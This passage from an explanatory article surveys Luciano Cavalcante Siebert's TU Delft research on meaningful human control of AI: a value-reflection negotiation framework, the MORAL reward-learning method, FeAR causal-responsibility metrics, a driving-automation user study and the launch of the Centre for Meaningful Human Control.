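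Their framework combines an engineering method with a philosophical one. The engineering method is a feedback loop in which a system monitors itself and its surroundings, analyses what it finds, plans a change and carries it out. Engineers designed the loop to relieve people of this work, but Jonker and colleagues involve people in every step again. The philosophical method is wide reflective equilibrium, associated with John Rawls, which means going back and forth between moral principles, judgements about particular cases and background theories, and adjusting each until they fit together. These principles, judgements and theories become the knowledge that the person and the machine share. Either can raise a concern, but the person has the final say on any change.

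The chapter's example is an imaginary extension of the Pocket Negotiator. A user wants to negotiate fairly with someone poorer, and the program offers her three definitions of fairness: a result in proportion to what each side put in, an equal result, or a larger share for whoever needs it more. She chooses the third, and the program helps her find offers that favour the other party. He rejects a generous one. The pattern of his bids suggests that he wants an equal deal, and the program alerts her to this. She talks to him and learns that he will accept only an equal deal. Realising that she has hurt his pride, she adds a side job that he could do for her. He can now receive more while giving more, so the deal satisfies both ideas of fairness.

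In this story, the program keeps the record and detects a pattern, while the user has the conversation, understands the hurt pride and thinks of the side job. That fits the argument that people must do the moral work, but it also makes the result depend on a perceptive and willing user. Jonker and colleagues warn that people may lose attention or motivation when a system rarely requires moral reflection. They didn't build the program, so the chapter describes a design but gives no evidence that it would improve anyone's decisions.

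Contestation, which starts the joint reflection in this framework, is also a theme of Sietze Kuilman's doctorate (2025), which Jonker and Cavalcante Siebert supervised with the Delft philosopher Stefan Buijsman. The four published *How to gain control and influence algorithms* in the same year. They propose contesting AI as a way to find the relevant reasons, which the tracking condition does not specify. In the automated job interview that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues used to illustrate their four properties, a rejected applicant might object that the software had marked her down for a speech impediment. Her objection would reveal a reason the designers had overlooked. But she could object only after the software had rejected her, and only if she had learned enough about the decision.

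## Work with Arkady Zgonnikov and the Centre for Meaningful Human Control

Siebert's research with Jonker is mostly about finding out what people value, while his work with Arkady Zgonnikov and David Abbink is mainly about machines that act and move among people. Zgonnikov and Abbink are in Delft's Department of Cognitive Robotics and study how people interact with robots and automated vehicles.

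The collaboration grew out of AiTech. Zgonnikov and Abbink co-wrote the programme's paper on the four properties of meaningful human control with Siebert, and its 2021 preprint is the earliest work in Siebert's dblp record that lists either of them as a co-author. A technical project with Zgonnikov called MORAL followed in January 2022.

### MORAL: learning from people with different priorities

Siebert and Zgonnikov wrote *MORAL* (Multi-Objective Reinforced Active Learning, 2022) with Peschl and Oliehoek. Most methods of inverse reinforcement learning infer a single reward function from people's behaviour, which makes it hard to handle demonstrators who want different things. *MORAL* presents a method that learns a separate reward function from each demonstrator and then weighs these functions according to a person's input.

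The first stage trains two programs against each other. One learns to imitate a demonstrator, and the other learns to distinguish the imitation from the real demonstrations. To do this, the second program has to learn a score that is high for actions the demonstrator would take. The researchers use that score as the reward function and repeat the process for each demonstrator.

In the second stage, the program multiplies each reward by a weight and adds the results. It doesn't know the right weights, so it starts by treating all the permitted combinations as equally likely. It trains an agent with the average weights, shows a person two of the agent's runs and asks which is better. Then it makes the weights that fit the answer more likely and trains the agent further. The program assumes that people usually, but not always, prefer the run with the higher weighted score:

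probability of choosing A over B = e^(score of A) ÷ (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

Suppose run A earns 1 for helping people and 0 for cleaning, and run B earns the reverse. If helping has a weight of 0.8 and cleaning 0.2, the weighted scores are 0.8 and 0.2, and the person has a 65% chance of choosing A. If the weights are swapped, the chance is 35%. So if the person chooses A, the odds of the first set of weights over the second rise by a factor of about 1.8. Because one answer gives so little information, the program searches for pairs of runs where even the less informative answer would rule out many possible weights.

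The team tested MORAL in simulated worlds divided into squares. In one, an agent has 75 steps in a burning room with six lost people and a fire extinguisher. The researchers wrote a reward for time spent at the extinguisher, but the agent had to learn from 50 demonstrations to rescue people. The simulated preferences favoured the run that saved more people, with time at the extinguisher as the tie-breaker. The team compared MORAL with a 2017 method by Paul Christiano and colleagues that learns a reward from such preferences alone.

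| Method | Questions | People saved, out of 6 | Steps at the extinguisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORAL | 25 | 5.76 | 40.1 |
| Preferences alone | 1,000 | 5.62 | 12.3 |

The difference in the number of questions overstates MORAL's advantage, because MORAL also had the demonstrations and the ready-made reward. Peschl and colleagues gave the other method more answers to compensate, but 1,000 answers still didn't teach it to combine the two tasks well.

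In the other, larger world, the agent delivers packages and can also help people, clean dirty tiles and avoid breaking vases. One simulated demonstrator helped people and another cleaned, and both avoided the vases. The team tried many different balances between delivering, helping and cleaning. With 25 answers for each balance, MORAL came close to most of them. The agent broke more vases when deliveries had priority, because the delivery reward ignored vases.

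The researchers then removed the delivery reward and gave answers that favoured breaking vases, but the agent still broke fewer vases as training went on. Both demonstrators had avoided vases, and the answers could only shift weight between the two rewards learned from them. Peschl and colleagues present this as protection against malicious answers, provided that all the learned rewards are safe. It also means that if every demonstrator had the same bad habit, a well-meaning person couldn't correct it by answering questions.

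MORAL, like Siebert's ultimatum game paper, uses a program that asks extra questions to find out how someone weighs competing goals, and all the people in both are simulated. Real answers would be less consistent, and when the team made a tenth of the answers random, the results moved noticeably further from the requested balance. MORAL also relies on one person to set the weights and so settle conflicts between demonstrators, but it doesn't address who should have that authority.

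Siebert and Zgonnikov, with Angelo Caregnato-Neto and two others, used inverse reinforcement learning again in ARMCHAIR (2025). It combines the method with model predictive control, in which a machine repeatedly plans a short way ahead, so that robots can collaborate with people.

### Measuring causal responsibility

Causal responsibility is the degree to which one agent's action brought about or constrained what happened to another, apart from moral blame. Existing theories often compare what happened with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. This comparison doesn't work in traffic, because a car that does nothing still obstructs other road users.

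George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility*, compare an agent's move with the move that others would expect of it, which they call the *move de rigueur*. The agent can be a person, a car or a robot. Their measure, FeAR, is the share of another agent's options that the actual move takes away:

FeAR = (*N* − *n*) ÷ *N*

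Here *n* is the number of moves the other agent can make without a collision, given what the first agent did, and *N* is the number it would have had if the first agent had made the expected move. The researchers limit the score to between −1 and 1 and add a tiny amount to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. A positive score means that the first agent was "assertive" and has some causal responsibility for what happens to the other, while a negative score means that it was "courteous" and left the other more room.

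In the simplest example, two cars are in a narrow lane, with car 1 to the left of car 2. Each can stay where it is or move up to four squares in either direction. If car 1 stays put, car 2 has six safe moves: one square to the left, staying, or one to four squares to the right. If car 1 moves one square to the right, it takes away car 2's move to the left and leaves five. When the expected move is to stay, the score is (6 − 5) ÷ 6, or 0.17.

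| What car 1 does | Car 2's safe moves | Score if cars should stay | Score if cars should move two squares right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One square left | 7 | −0.17 | −0.75 |
| Stays | 6 | 0 | −0.50 |
| One square right | 5 | 0.17 | −0.25 |
| Two squares right | 4 | 0.33 | 0 |

Moving one square to the right is assertive in a lane where cars should stand still, but courteous in one where they should keep moving. Someone therefore has to choose the expected move before doing any calculation, and much of the judgement is in that choice. George and colleagues acknowledge that defining expected moves for every situation is difficult.

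The score leaves out what the agents knew, what they intended and what happened earlier, all of which matter to moral responsibility. George and colleagues mention an automated car that brakes abruptly for a child and is then hit from behind. Braking takes options away from the following driver, so the car could get a positive score even though few people would blame it. If braking for children were set as the expected move, the score would be zero, but only because someone had already decided that braking was right. The formula also counts every safe move equally, so losing the only sensible option affects the score no more than losing one nobody would choose.

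FeAR also treats people and machines alike. That suits mixed traffic, but a high score for a robot doesn't show which person should be held responsible for its actions. The tracing condition for meaningful human control requires such a person, so an investigator can at most use FeAR to decide where to start looking.

### Continuous motion and groups

Real cars and pedestrians don't move in whole squares, so *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2025) describes a move by the strength and direction of an agent's acceleration. These form a two-dimensional space of possible moves, which the program divides into small cells. It marks a cell as safe only if none of its moves leads to a collision, then adds up the safe area. The formula is the same, but uses areas instead of numbers of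 moves. Zgonnikov, Siebert and Abbink supervised Ashwin George in this research.

In one example, a robot makes a U-turn in front of a pedestrian, who slows down. The robot's turn reduces the pedestrian's safe area by 30% compared with carrying on at a constant speed, which gives a score of 0.3. The pedestrian's slowing enlarges the robot's safe area by 10%, which gives a score of −0.1.

When two agents' paths cross, slowing down can be assertive because it keeps an agent in the way for longer, while speeding up clears the path. This goes against the common view that the faster road user is the more aggressive one. A score can also reflect influence when the agents don't crash or even cross paths, for example when they pass so close that each limits where the other can swerve.

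A robot could use the scores to choose its next move if it could predict what everyone else would do. It might minimise the average restriction it imposes on others, or protect whoever it restricts most. George and colleagues found that such rules can lead to very different moves, so engineers would still have to decide what counts as fair.

The measure fails when two agents close in on a third from opposite sides. The third agent has no safe move left, yet the other two score zero because neither made a difference alone. If either had made the expected move, the other would still have caused a collision.

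George, Guenov and colleagues (2026) solve this in *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* by replacing the moves of a whole group at once. If both agents had made the expected move, the agent in the middle would have had some safe options. In fact it has none, so the pair's joint score is 1, the maximum.

Holding everyone nearby responsible would create the opposite problem. The program therefore tests single agents first, then pairs and larger groups, and keeps those whose moves reduce the affected agent's options. It then looks for agents who would have an influence only if others were absent. For example, a second car blocking a road makes no difference while a nearer car already blocks it, but would if the nearer car were gone, so the program ranks the second car lower.

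In a simulated scene with a robot and seven pedestrians, individual scores show the robot restricting three of them. The group analysis shows that it restricts all seven, four of them only in combination with another pedestrian. In the team's random simulations with eight agents, group effects were most common when everyone rushed across an intersection, and became rarer as the others got farther from the affected agent.

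These tests used the grid again, and the simulated agents neither learned nor reacted to one another. George and colleagues also fill a narrower gap than a responsibility gap in the usual sense. They can identify a group that caused something when no individual did so alone, but this leaves open whether anyone in the group deserves blame.

### How drivers experience control

The 2026 driving study, which Abbink also co-wrote, examined people rather than simulated agents. An earlier study by Niek Beckers, Siebert, Jonker, Abbink and another colleague found that people blame drivers of partly automated cars for crashes they can't reasonably avoid. George and colleagues asked how much control and responsibility the drivers themselves feel, and whether their behaviour reveals it.

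The 24 participants, aged 23 to 36, came from Delft's student and research community. Each wore a virtual-reality headset and held a steering wheel that could push back. The car kept to 50 kilometres an hour on a two-way country road, and participants steered it past slower traffic while avoiding oncoming vehicles. In every automated trial the system made one silent error, steering towards a motorcyclist as if it hadn't detected them. The car would hit the motorcycle unless the driver stepped in.

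Each participant drove one trial manually and four with each of two kinds of automation. In haptic shared control, the driver and the system steer at the same time and the driver feels the system's force through the wheel. In traded control, the system steers until the driver turns the wheel hard enough to take over completely, and resumes about a second after the driver stops steering.

The researchers made eight predictions about how behaviour would differ between the two modes, and the data supported four. With shared control, drivers reacted sooner to the error, took over more often, used less peak force and kept a larger time margin from the motorcycle. The differences in reaction time and takeovers may be partly due to the team detecting a driver's intervention differently in each mode.

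Another 15 predictions linked behaviour to what drivers reported feeling, and only one held. The more the driver and the system pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood their intentions. The *p*-value for this link (0.001) is low enough to pass a strict correction for testing 15 predictions. But the car followed a fixed path regardless of what the driver intended. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to people's reasons, and a system that gives way easily can apparently make people feel understood without doing so.

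Unexpectedly, drivers who reacted later felt more in control. Shared control produced both faster reactions and higher ratings for control, which counts against complacency as an explanation. George and colleagues suggest that late reactions require bigger corrections, which may give drivers a stronger sense of having done something. If so, a designer who relied on drivers' ratings could favour a system that leaves drivers less time to avoid a crash.

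Drivers rated shared control higher for sufficient control, understanding the car, working together, safety and trust, although the team treats these comparisons as exploratory. Responsibility ratings were high in both modes and didn't differ significantly. The researchers had told participants they were responsible, and that seems to have been enough to make them feel responsible, even with a system that could limit their ability to act on that responsibility. People may therefore accept the same unfair blame that observers in the earlier study assigned to drivers.

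With so few participants, modest links could easily have gone undetected, so the 14 failed predictions don't show that behaviour and perception are unrelated. George and colleagues offer the study mainly as a method that others can reuse, and they state that feeling in control doesn't prove that someone is in control.

### The handbook and the centre

Siebert co-edited the *Research Handbook on Meaningful Human Control of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Edward Elgar, 2024) with Giulio Mecacci, Daniele Amoroso, Abbink, Jeroen van den Hoven and Filippo Santoni de Sio. The editors include the two philosophers who proposed the tracking and tracing conditions, and engineers trying to apply them. One chapter, by Simeon Calvert, Stig Johnsen and Ashwin George, covers the design of automated vehicles and traffic systems.

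The handbook's release coincided with the launch of TU Delft's Centre for Meaningful Human Control on 1 October 2024. AlgoSoc's programme for the day, *Symposium and Opening Centre for Meaningful Human Control* (2024), lists Abbink as scientific director and Siebert and Zgonnikov as co-directors. TU Delft's *Launch of the Centre for Meaningful Human Control* (2024) lists all three as co-directors and reports that around 100 researchers and practitioners attended. Speakers came from universities, the European Parliament, the Netherlands Court of Audit and the Dutch Vehicle Authority.

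According to its undated web page, *Meaningful Human Control Center*, the centre aims to connect academics and practitioners who want to conceptualise, design, implement and assess systems under meaningful human control. It brings together expertise from AiTech and from a Dutch Research Council project on automated driving that ran from 2017 to 2021. It wants to keep a much wider group in control than the drivers in the 2026 study, including users, bystanders, designers, organisations and policymakers. The systems it covers range from cars to software that sets the prices of services.

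Siebert, Zgonnikov and Abbink all still gave the centre as an affiliation in 2026, on the group-responsibility paper in February and the driving study in May. No dated source confirms who directed it that year. The two papers show that research continued, but not what else the centre was doing.
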